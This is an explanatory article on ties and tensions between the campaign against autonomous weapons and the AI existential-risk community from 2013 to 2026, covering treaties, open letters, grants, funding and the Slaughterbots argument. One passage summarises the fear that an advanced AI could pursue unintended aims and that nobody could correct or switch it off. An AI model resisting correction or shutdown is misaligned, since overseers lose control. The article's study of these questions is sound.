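# Autonomous weapons campaigners and the AI existential-risk community: ties and tensions, 2013 to 2026

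## Two movements and their vocabulary before 2015

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since the early 2010s, two movements have tried to limit such weapons, for different reasons. One grew out of humanitarian disarmament, which is arms control based on the harm weapons do to people rather than on the balance of power between states. It works mainly through Stop Killer Robots ("the campaign" for short), an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that launched in April 2013 and wants a treaty. The other is the existential-risk community, the researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern about AI is that it could cause catastrophe or human extinction. Its most active organisation on autonomous weapons is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014.

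The two movements have shared money and platforms since 2015. They have also quarrelled over why autonomous weapons are wrong, which ones a treaty should ban, and whether the subject deserves so much attention compared with other dangers. People who want international rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) now look to the campaign against autonomous weapons for lessons. Much of the movements' later disagreement comes from what each believed before they met.

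### Humanitarian disarmament and the founding of the campaign

For a long time, states negotiated arms control agreements for their own safety. Docherty (2013), in *Ending Civilian Suffering*, sorts modern weapons treaties by purpose. The bans on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) are "security" treaties, which governments wanted in order to remove a threat to themselves, though civilians also benefited. "Humanitarian" treaties exist to protect individual civilians, and the first was the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. They completely ban the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of a weapon, and require states to clear weapons left in the ground by past wars and to help survivors. Docherty places "hybrid" treaties, which weigh military needs against suffering, between these two types. She acknowledges that the lines between the types sometimes blur. Her scheme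 is an insider's view, since she worked for Human Rights Watch and took part in the negotiations on cluster munitions.

*Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023) defines humanitarian disarmament as an approach that puts the security and well-being of people before that of states. Campaigners have applied this approach well beyond mines. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners, lists the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons among the movement's results and names autonomous weapons as its main unfinished task.

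Representatives of seven NGOs founded the campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. A month later Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on the legal and ethical case against "fully autonomous weapons". Two days after that the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) welcomed the directive as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, lasting up to ten years unless senior officials waived it. That reading was generous, because the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not plainly require a person to approve each attack.

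The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, the day after 60 people from 33 NGOs in ten countries had met there to plan. It demanded a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The founders gave their reasons in the launch release, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). They argued that machines lack the judgment the law of war requires to tell soldiers from civilians and to decide whether the harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. They also argued that when a machine kills unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer should answer for it. They feared a robotic arms race, and thought governments might go to war more readily if their own soldiers ran less risk. Their overarching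 moral objection, which the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams stated at the launch, was that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines crosses a fundamental line.

The humanitarian campaign made some strategic arguments from its first day. Its warnings about an arms race and a lower threshold for war concerned stability between states and did not depend on what happened to any particular victim.

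Its leadership is similarly mixed. The first steering committee had nine members. Five are still on it: Human Rights Watch, the British weapons-law group Article 36, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now PAX), and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a body of roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. The other four were the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' organisation whose central aim is to eliminate weapons of mass destruction. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, Amnesty International, the Nigerian youth organisation CYMEF, the Latin American network SEHLAC, and Protection, an NGO with bases in Egypt and France, now hold those seats. When Pugwash left, the committee lost the member closest in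 outlook to people who worry about global catastrophe.

Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021, and Mines Action Canada later handled its money and staff. In August 2025 the campaign began operating as an independent Swiss association with a secretariat in Geneva. By the end of that year it had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, a tenth more than a year earlier.

Stop Killer Robots has also changed its goal, from the comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons that its founders asked for to a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" them, as its 2025 mission statement puts it. In the same statement, the campaign addresses "digital dehumanisation", which it defines as a process in which people are reduced to data and then harmed when machines or other people act on that data. The term applies to weapons that fire on a heat signature, but also to border control and policing. In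 2025 the campaign widened its mandate to include software that proposes targets for a human to approve. This software is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because a person still decides.

### Existential risk and the people who study it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions but left survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A regime or machine that nobody could ever remove might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people.

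The distinction affects how its users set priorities. Many of them reason by expected harm, which is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, and the figure is much higher for anyone who also counts the future generations that would never exist. By this reasoning, a small chance of extinction can outweigh a certain but limited harm. The weak point is the probability, which is at best an educated guess for events that have never happened.

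The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The effective altruism movement grew alongside these institutes. Its members try to work out, using evidence and calculation, where money and effort do the most good, and some of them concluded that preventing extinction was the top priority. Donors with fortunes from technology companies, including Tallinn, paid for much of the early work.

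Advanced AI moved to the centre of this community's concerns because its members feared losing control of it. They worried that people would build a system more capable than themselves, that it would pursue aims its makers had not intended, and that nobody would be able to correct it or switch it off. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought this argument to a wide readership in 2014. The argument does not depend on armed machines, though they might make such a failure worse.

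According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, FLI was founded in March 2014 to address existential risks from technologies such as advanced AI and biotechnology. Its founders were Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. It held its first public event, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 May. The actor Alan Alda moderated, and the speakers included the geneticist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek. FLI took up autonomous weapons only the following year, out of a general worry about powerful technology rather than from earlier disarmament work.

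### Which weapons count, and which are in dispute

States still do not all agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon system, but the working definitions are similar. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* describes systems that select and apply force to targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Once a person switches the weapon on, its sensor readings determine what it hits. The operator may therefore not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when, or where, as the Turkish news channel Anews explained in November 2026. The definition covers some weapons that use no AI, but it excludes drones that a pilot steers and fires by remote control, however advanced they are.

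A warship's last line of defence against missiles is an autonomous weapon by any of the definitions above. Radar detects an incoming missile, a computer tracks it, and a gun fires within seconds, too fast for a sailor to approve each burst. The crew's only decision is to switch the system on. The system provokes little objection because it fires at objects that are plainly missiles, in a small space and for a short time. Human Rights Watch accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years within similar limits on type, duration, area and surroundings.

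A loitering munition that seeks radars is a harder case. After launch, it circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives and explodes. Its target is equipment, although the radar's crew may well die. The operator chooses the region and the kind of signal but not the particular radar, and cannot be sure what will be next to it an hour later. The argument over such weapons is mostly about how large an area they may search, how long they may fly, and whether someone can call them back.

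An anti-personnel autonomous weapon is one designed or used to attack people rather than vehicles, missiles or other objects. An example is a drone that uses software to compare its camera images with a human shape, a uniform or a face, and attacks when it finds a match. The dispute is sharpest over these weapons. The campaign wants a complete prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. Governments have not agreed to such a prohibition, and some of them doubt that new binding rules are needed.

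The examples also help explain why the campaign's demand changed. In 2013 Human Rights Watch described fully autonomous weapons as "potential future weapons", and a blanket ban on weapons that did not yet exist was a coherent request. The broader definition now in use includes equipment that navies already rely on, so a ban on everything it covers would be a much larger demand than the founders made.

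The campaign judges whether a weapon is acceptable by a standard it calls meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, direct and answer for each use of force. For the radar-seeking munition, the operator would have to know what signals trigger an attack and what else is in the area, set limits on place and time, and be someone a court could hold responsible. The 2013 launch slogan, keeping a human "in the loop", was looser. It would cover a soldier who has ten seconds to approve a target proposed by software and may have no idea why the software proposed it. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude that case, but how much understanding is enough remains open to argument. The United States delegation opposed even the term "human control" at the Geneva talks in March 2026.

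### The convention and its decision rule

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, Docherty's chief example of a hybrid treaty. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes it as a framework with general provisions, to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another, which is how a protocol on autonomous weapons could come about. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Iran and North Korea are not parties. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts,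 where governments negotiate despite the group's name.

The CCW decides by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no state formally objects. Consensus differs from unanimity because a state can dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text through, as UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. Consensus is attractive because a rule on weapons has more weight when the states that own the weapons have accepted it. But one objector can stop all the others, and Mexico among others now calls this a veto. Ebo and Prizeman add that a state that agrees with the objector can keep quiet and let it take the blame, so the number of open opponents may understate the opposition.

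The CCW has long made decisions by consensus. A United Nations document for its 2001 review conference affirmed that the parties had always done so and had never decided anything by vote. Campaigners like to recall at least one result. On 13 October 1995, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference*, the parties adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons by consensus. This banned a weapon before anyone had used it. But blinding lasers were a narrow class of device, while autonomy can be built into almost any weapon. The International Human Rights Clinic accuses Russia of abusing consensus to block progress towards a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it). At the November 2026 review conference, the parties agreed only to extend the experts' work for two years, without settling whether its result would be legally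 binding.

### Where each side begins

Humanitarian campaigners start with the law of war and the person under attack. They ask whether the attacker could distinguish that person from a fighter, whether a human decided to kill them, and whether anyone will be held accountable. Existential-risk researchers start with expected global harm, which depends on how many people could die, how likely that is, and whether humanity could recover.

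The two sets of questions concern different dangers. Suppose a drone with no operator finds and kills one enemy soldier and harms no one else. Many in the campaign would still consider this wrong, but it would add almost nothing to an estimate of global risk. Now suppose AI software in a nuclear command centre gives the president a false warning of attack. No machine has selected a target, so there is no autonomous weapon in the campaign's sense, but someone who studies existential risk may consider this the most alarming military use of AI.

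The groups overlap. The campaign's founders warned of an arms race, and Pugwash helped lead the coalition before FLI existed. Humanitarian campaigners worked for the 2017 nuclear ban, and the International Human Rights Clinic now advises them to add national-security arguments where humanitarian ones don't persuade. Someone who fears extinction can also think it wrong in itself for a machine to kill a human being.

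Priorities also differ within each side. Human Rights Watch, a founder of the campaign, does no work on nuclear disarmament, while the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, another founder, wants total disarmament. The existential-risk community includes people who put nuclear war or engineered pandemics ahead of AI, as well as effective altruists who doubted that a campaign against autonomous weapons was a good use of money.

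## Money and joint work from the 2015 open letter onward

In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a ban on autonomous weapons. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits the idea to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. FLI hosted it on its website, verified the signatures and managed the list.

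### The open letter and its reception

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria. It does not count cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons. The signatories thought autonomous weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades.

The 2015 open letter argued mainly that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no rare or costly materials, so every significant military power would be able to mass-produce them. Some would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market, who could use them to assassinate people, subdue a population or kill members of one ethnic group. The signatories expected autonomous weapons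 to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" unless governments stopped the race before it began.

The later steps in the letter's argument are easier to accept than the first, since cheap weapons made in large numbers do tend to spread, as the Kalashnikov did. But the signatories gave no argument for the first step, that one power's programme would set off a global race. They also did not explain how a treaty would restrain a power that already wanted the weapons.

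The signatories also appealed to their profession's interests. Most chemists and biologists have no wish to build chemical or biological weapons and have supported the treaties against them. The signatories wrote that AI researchers likewise did not want others to tarnish their field with autonomous weapons and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits.

The 2015 letter contains neither the campaigners' central claim, that a machine wrongs a person by deciding to kill them, nor the existential-risk community's central concern, extinction or loss of control over AI. The signatories noted the dispute over whether robots would save soldiers' lives or make governments readier to fight, but treated the arms race as the key question. People from either movement could therefore sign without accepting the other's reasons.

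The letter ends by calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is narrower than the comprehensive ban the campaign's founders wanted. The word "offensive" would allow a warship's automatic defence against missiles. But the signatories did not define the word, so an air force could describe a munition that hunts enemy radars as offensive or defensive, depending on the war.

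A day after the launch, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers, and the total has since passed 34,000. Most signatories were therefore members of the public, but the researchers gave the letter its authority. They included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff, as well as Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook.

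The existential-risk community was well represented among the letter's signatories. *Researchers urge UN to ban autonomous weapons*, a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists two of the centre's founders, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, and its advisers Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Russell. Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, also signed from the humanitarian side, according to a copy of the letter on the website Portside.

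The campaign welcomed the letter on the day of its release. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) described the researchers as "swelling the ranks" of a growing movement and pointed them to the next diplomatic date, 13 November, when the CCW's parties would decide whether to continue their talks. It also said that the press had concentrated on famous names such as Musk and Hawking. Huddleston's *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2015) is one example. The campaign's notice named ten women among the signatories, most of them professors.

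Article 36, the British weapons-law group on the campaign's steering committee, used the occasion to press its own government. The United Kingdom had said that its weapons would remain under human control and that no new law was necessary. In *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned*, Article 36 complained that British officials had not worked out in any detail how they would keep that control.

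Campaigners also adopted the researchers' strategic language. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Scientific American essay written on behalf of the coalition, combines a moral obligation to work for a ban with warnings about arms races and global security. The coalition then had 54 member organisations in 25 countries, less than a fifth of its present size, and the support of several thousand scientists helped it considerably.

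### The grant to Heather Roff

The two movements had already been in contact for half a year. On 2–4 January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, with Musk and Tallinn among the guests. FLI invited Heather Roff, a University of Denver scholar, to speak about autonomous weapons. Roff belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had helped found the campaign.

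After the conference, FLI published an earlier open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell and FLI's Max Tegmark helped draft the 12-page document of research priorities attached to it. One of its questions was how to define meaningful human control over weapons. The document used the same phrase for the more general problem of how people could keep control of any AI system once it was running and correct it if they had built it wrongly. The weapons question was the campaign's, and the general problem is close to the existential-risk community's main fear. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* welcomed the attention to autonomous weapons.

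On 15 January Musk announced that he would give the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research grants. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals. By August FLI had chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

Roff led one of them, for which FLI recommended a grant of $136,918, about 2% of the $7 million. According to the grant page, Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, governments had adopted "meaningful human control" as a tool for discussion without settling what it meant. Roff's team planned to supply a framework for the concept and build a public dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, to show which functions were already automatic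 and how people kept them under control.

Article 36 was Roff's partner in the project, responsible for carrying the results into diplomacy. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* says the team would bring engineers, lawyers, ethicists and diplomats together and feed their work into the CCW talks. This is the clearest financial link between FLI and the campaign's leadership, but it is indirect because the grant went to an academic. Neither organisation states how much of the money, if any, reached Article 36. Musk may not have paid for the grant, since Open Philanthropy also funded the programme he supported.

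Roff also helped to draft the July letter, as Article 36 reported. FLI was funding her at the time to work out what meaningful human control means, and the letter called for a ban on weapons beyond such control. The money is unlikely to have shaped her views, because she belonged to the robot arms control committee before FLI had any grants to give. But the timing does show how unsettled the central standard was, because the signatories asked for the ban before Roff's team had worked out its boundary.

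### The pledge of 2018

A second letter followed on 21 August 2017. According to Future of Life Institute (2017), the founders and chief executives of nearly 100 AI and robotics companies in 26 countries called on the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. The letter came out on the day governments had originally planned to begin the next stage of their talks.

Both letters asked governments to act, but in 2018 FLI asked the people who build AI to restrict themselves. On 18 July, Tegmark announced a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Stockholm, at the same annual conference where Russell and Walsh had launched the 2015 letter. According to *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed by then.

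The reasons given for opposing autonomous weapons had changed since 2015. Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* first argues on moral grounds that people should never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. It objects to machines making such decisions when somebody else, or nobody, would bear the blame. This moral argument is close to the one the campaign's founders made in 2013. The pledge then argues on strategic grounds that the weapons would destabilise every country, and that one group's decision to build them could start an arms race that the world has no means of managing. It also warns that governments could oppress people by linking the weapons to surveillance data.

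Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree to any monitoring, and the text sets no penalty for breaking the promise. It also does not define "support", which matters to a company that sells general-purpose software to an army.

FLI's definition narrows the pledge further. Conn explains that the term covers only weapons that kill people without a human making the final decision, not systems that merely defend against other weapons. An engineer could therefore write software that proposes targets, an issue the campaign took up in 2025, without breaking the pledge.

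Tegmark praised the signatories for moving "from talk to action". Many of them gave up little by signing, because the list consists largely of universities, learned societies and small technology companies that had no weapons business. A maker of autonomous vehicles such as Clearpath Robotics, however, may have turned away customers. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, but Google is not on the list. Jeffrey Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, and many Google engineers signed as individuals, which did not commit the company.

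At least eight members of the campaign signed the pledge, based on a comparison with Stop Killer Robots' online directory, *Member organisations*. They include Article 36, the campaign's New Zealand branch, the Colombian campaign against landmines and Scientists for Global Responsibility. The pledge refers readers to the campaign's website for more information. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Verdict that the companies' support would "help greatly with negotiations at the United Nations".

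At the time, 26 countries, including China, had endorsed a ban (Fortune, 2018). The number on the pledge's page later rose to 30. There is no sign that the pledge caused the increase, and FLI describes the governments' positions as independent of it.

In the same month, FLI ran a podcast about killer robots. Four of its six guests came from the campaign or its steering committee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *July 2018 Newsletter* (2018). They were Richard Moyes of Article 36; Mary Wareham and Bonnie Docherty, whom FLI introduced as founders of the campaign; and Peter Asaro of the robot arms control committee. The other two were Walsh and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon adviser. By then FLI had also released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny assassin drones.

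### Open Philanthropy's doubts about stigma

The pledge and the campaign both rest on the idea that governments will find it harder to build and use a weapon if enough respected people treat it as shameful. Tegmark said at the launch that AI could help the world "if we stigmatize and prevent its abuse", and the campaign's annual reports have chapters on "building stigma".

Open Philanthropy, one of FLI's funders, had questioned this theory two years earlier in connection with nuclear weapons. In March 2016 it gave FLI $100,000 in general support and published its reasoning in *Future of Life Institute — General Support*. FLI's plans for the year included a campaign to persuade universities, cities and individuals not to invest in companies that produce new nuclear weapons. FLI expected to spend about $100,000 on the campaign, half of it on research to identify the companies and most of the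 rest on part-time student organisers.

Open Philanthropy considered this the most uncertain of FLI's projects. It understood the plan as increasing the stigma around nuclear weapons so that decision-makers would move towards policies with fewer of them, and it guessed that successful divestment would be only weakly linked to wider attitudes on nuclear policy. It also suspected that FLI's strength, drawing scientists' attention to a neglected danger, might not be what other subjects needed. FLI could make AI risk respectable because few eminent people had discussed it, whereas nuclear weapons have had eminent critics since 1945.

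Open Philanthropy still gave the money because it thought that nuclear advocacy needed new voices, that small wins might prepare FLI for more ambitious work, and that even a failed campaign would show what FLI could do outside AI. It made another three general grants in 2018, 2019 and 2020, totaling $526,000.

Open Philanthropy's doubt applies only partly to autonomous weapons. It was a guess about one tactic, based on some study of nuclear policy but not tested. Stigma also had less to overcome, because few armed forces in 2016 depended on weapons that choose human targets, whereas nuclear states have built their defence plans around their arsenals for decades. But the causal gap that Open Philanthropy identified is the same in both cases. A scientist who refuses to build a weapon, or a fund that refuses to finance one, changes a government's policy only if the government needs that scientist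 or fund, or cares what they think.

The campaign has since begun to approach investors itself. In the third quarter of 2025, it and Etica Funds launched a statement in which investors ask governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. This is a more direct route than hoping that divestment will change attitudes.

### Where FLI's later money went

FLI became much richer in the 2020s. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a large amount of cryptocurrency. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million. That year it gave $26.7 million to other charities and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, according to its audited *Financial Statements*.

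A single donor provided 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025, and the accounts record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. The accounts do not name Lightcone's funders or mention Buterin. FLI ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, about five weeks of spending, so it depends on continued funding from the foundation.

Some of FLI's grants concern military AI. In September 2024 it gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation that scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (FAS, 2024) describes an 18-month project of workshops, fellowships and research on how AI affects global dangers. Its subjects include "autonomy and lethality", nuclear deterrence, bioengineering and cyber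 security. The grant was eleven times the size of Roff's. It went to experts who advise policymakers and did not require them to argue for a treaty.

In July 2025 FLI announced a grant of $350,000 to the Peace Research and Education Program, under Marine Ragnet, a little over 1% of what FLI gave to charities that year. Future of Life Institute's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025) names the recipient and the sum but does not describe the work, so only the title suggests a link to weapons.

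None of the institutional grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publicised for 2025 went to a campaign against autonomous weapons. *2025 Grants* lists funding for journalism on the AI industry, a fellowship that starts people on careers in European AI policy, a faith-based initiative in Utah, a project on AI and family life, and films and videos for a general audience. FLI calls the list a selection, and it made many other grants that year through open calls for proposals, so the list is a better guide to its priorities than to its total spending.

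### What the campaign lives on

Stop Killer Robots has a far smaller budget than FLI. Between August and December 2025, the first five months of its new Swiss association, it received about CHF 721,000 in donations and CHF 478,000 in grants. It spent about CHF 481,000, mainly on communications and staff, and carried the rest forward. It therefore spent roughly CHF 96,000 a month, while FLI was spending about $3.8 million a month, more than thirty times as much. This comparison understates what humanitarian groups spend on the issue, because member organisations such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International pay for their own work.

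Most of the campaign's money came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, both in 2025 and in the twelve months to March 2025. In the earlier period, the money also passed through Mines Action Canada. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* names one further donor, a private Japanese organisation called United Peace International. Human Rights Watch has acted as fiscal sponsor for gifts from the public, receiving them on the campaign's behalf. Between June 2024 and March 2025, the campaign gave its own members $232,280 in small grants, more than FLI awarded to Roff. The grants funded national work in 26 countries and several regional and thematic projects.

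The campaign does not name FLI as a funder in its annual reports for 2024 or 2025, and there is no evidence that FLI paid the coalition directly then or earlier. The earlier finances are less clear, though, and whether FLI paid the coalition between 2021 and 2023, just after Buterin's gift, remains an open question. Nothing published settles whether FLI has ever formally joined the coalition, although in 2015 the campaign wrote about it as a separate organisation that works "to mitigate existential risks to humanity".

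The Swiss foundation's role makes it harder still to say whose money supports the campaign. It hosts donor-advised funds, in which private donors give money and recommend where it should go, and the foundation's staff handle the administration. It has set up 125 such funds since 2006. Swiss Philanthropy Foundation's *Presenting the Peace Fund* (2025) describes one that supports only three organisations: Stop Killer Robots, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and Lex International, which promotes treaties that protect people from war. The foundation does not name the fund's donors.

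The foundation gives partly out of concern about catastrophe. It lists both preventing nuclear winter and banning killer robots among the fund's aims, and it praises the nuclear ban treaty for establishing that "extinction-level weapons" are unacceptable. Donors who worry about global catastrophe may therefore be funding some of the campaign's work without FLI's involvement.

These figures give little evidence that the campaign depends on FLI. The only documented grant was a small one in 2015 to a researcher who already belonged to the movement. FLI mainly gave campaigners access to famous scientists and their audiences, and campaigners gave FLI expertise and a route into the diplomatic talks. The financial distance means the campaign misses out on a potentially large source of money, since FLI's grants to other charities in 2025 would have covered the campaign's central spending for about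 two decades. It also means the campaign can disagree with FLI in public without risking its staff's salaries.

The campaign's main financial weakness is its reliance on one Geneva foundation. Its leaders recognised this, and their priority for 2025 was to find more donors who would commit to several years of funding. At the end of that year, most of the money still came through the same foundation.

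## Slaughterbots and the argument from mass destruction, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017 Stuart Russell and FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes about tiny drones that find and kill people without an operator. Russell wanted to show why some autonomous weapons might count as weapons of mass destruction, since the number of people a small group could kill would be limited only by how many drones they had. This argument comes from the existential-risk community more than from humanitarian disarmament, because it depends on the number of deaths rather than the wrong done to each victim. Humanitarian campaigners still helped to publicise it from the start.

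### The film and its audience

Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he and his colleagues had failed to explain the danger to either the public or officials. A senior US defence official had assured them that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the Terminator films, but they had a different danger in mind. Russell wrote a one-page outline for a film and found a production company, which replaced most of the outline. Once they had roughly agreed on a script, FLI paid for the production, which used computer-generated imagery for all the drones.

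The film opens with the head of a fictional arms company demonstrating his new drone on a mannequin. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* quotes his sales pitch, in which a bomber releases $25 million worth of the drones, "enough to kill half a city". The buyer only has to describe the enemy by features such as age, sex, uniform and ethnicity. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. Russell then appears and warns that the technologies in the film already exist and only need to be combined and miniaturised. Common Dreams (2017) quotes his closing line, "the window to act is closing fast".

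The campaign hosted a screening in Geneva on 13 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Stuart Russell?*, as the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts held its first talks on autonomous weapons. The partnership was close enough that Xconomy credited the film to the campaign instead of FLI. Some campaigners also defended the plot. Thomas Küchenmeister, who ran Facing Finance, a German member of the coalition, says in DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* that such weapons are "only a small step away".

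### How autonomy changes the scale of killing

With ordinary weapons, the number of deaths depends roughly on the number of people doing the killing, because rifles, tanks and aircraft need soldiers to aim them. If drones select their own targets, one person can launch ten or ten thousand. The limit is the number of drones, which depends on money and factories.

Russell compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same operation for each one and the company buys more computers as needed. He told Crowder that "you can have as much death as you want" once a machine takes over the decision to kill.

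A weapon of this kind is a scalable weapon of mass destruction. Very few people can kill very many with it, because the number killed no longer depends on the number of operators. Most existing autonomous weapons are not like this. A warship's missile defence fires at missiles, and a munition that hunts radars can destroy only as many radars as the enemy has. Russell thought the argument applied much less to submarine warfare and air combat, and that a treaty might exempt them. The argument applies mainly to anti-personnel weapons, for which every person in a city is a potential target.

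The definition counts the people who launch the weapons but not those who make them. Building drones by the hundred thousand takes factories, suppliers and a large workforce. Similarly, a few people can fire nuclear weapons, but only states have built them. A drone swarm could therefore be a weapon of mass destruction and still be out of reach for a terrorist cell.

Russell also acknowledged that autonomy adds little to a small attack. An attacker with a few dozen drones "may as well" use human pilots, who were more effective in 2017. Only an attacker with tens of thousands of drones has to do without pilots.

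### Aguirre's estimate

In 2020, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, quantified the argument from mass destruction in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He was writing for effective altruists who doubted that the issue mattered. He also argued that limits on these weapons would set a precedent for governing advanced AI and make accidental wars less likely.

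Aguirre assumed that mass production could bring the price of a drone down to $100, that half of the drones would succeed, and that delivering them would double the cost. The cost per death is then twice the price of a drone divided by the success rate:

2 × $100 ÷ 0.5 = $400

At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre noted that countries spend billions of dollars developing nuclear weapons, then tens to hundreds of millions on each warhead. He added that a 100-kiloton explosion over central San Francisco would kill an estimated 200,000 people. He concluded that a swarm would be about as cost-effective as a nuclear weapon and far cheaper to develop.

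The salesman in the film promises even more. At $400 a death, his $25 million would pay for 62,500 deaths, or half the population of a city of 125,000. To kill half of a city of a million, he would have to cut the cost to $50 a death.

Aguirre called his inputs plausible but did not derive them from any test, and the cost per death depends heavily on the success rate. If only one drone in twenty succeeded, each death would cost $4,000, and 100,000 deaths would take two million drones and $400 million. The same money would buy about eight Minuteman III missiles at $48.5 million each, including warheads, the price Maas, Matteucci and Cooke give in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe. A nuclear power would then have little financial reason to prefer drones, but a country without nuclear weapons might still prefer them because it would avoid the cost of a nuclear programme and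 would not need uranium or plutonium.

Aguirre thought that governments would be more willing to use swarms than other weapons of mass destruction. Attackers could choose their victims by ethnicity, language or clothing, which might ease their consciences, and could seize territory with its buildings intact.

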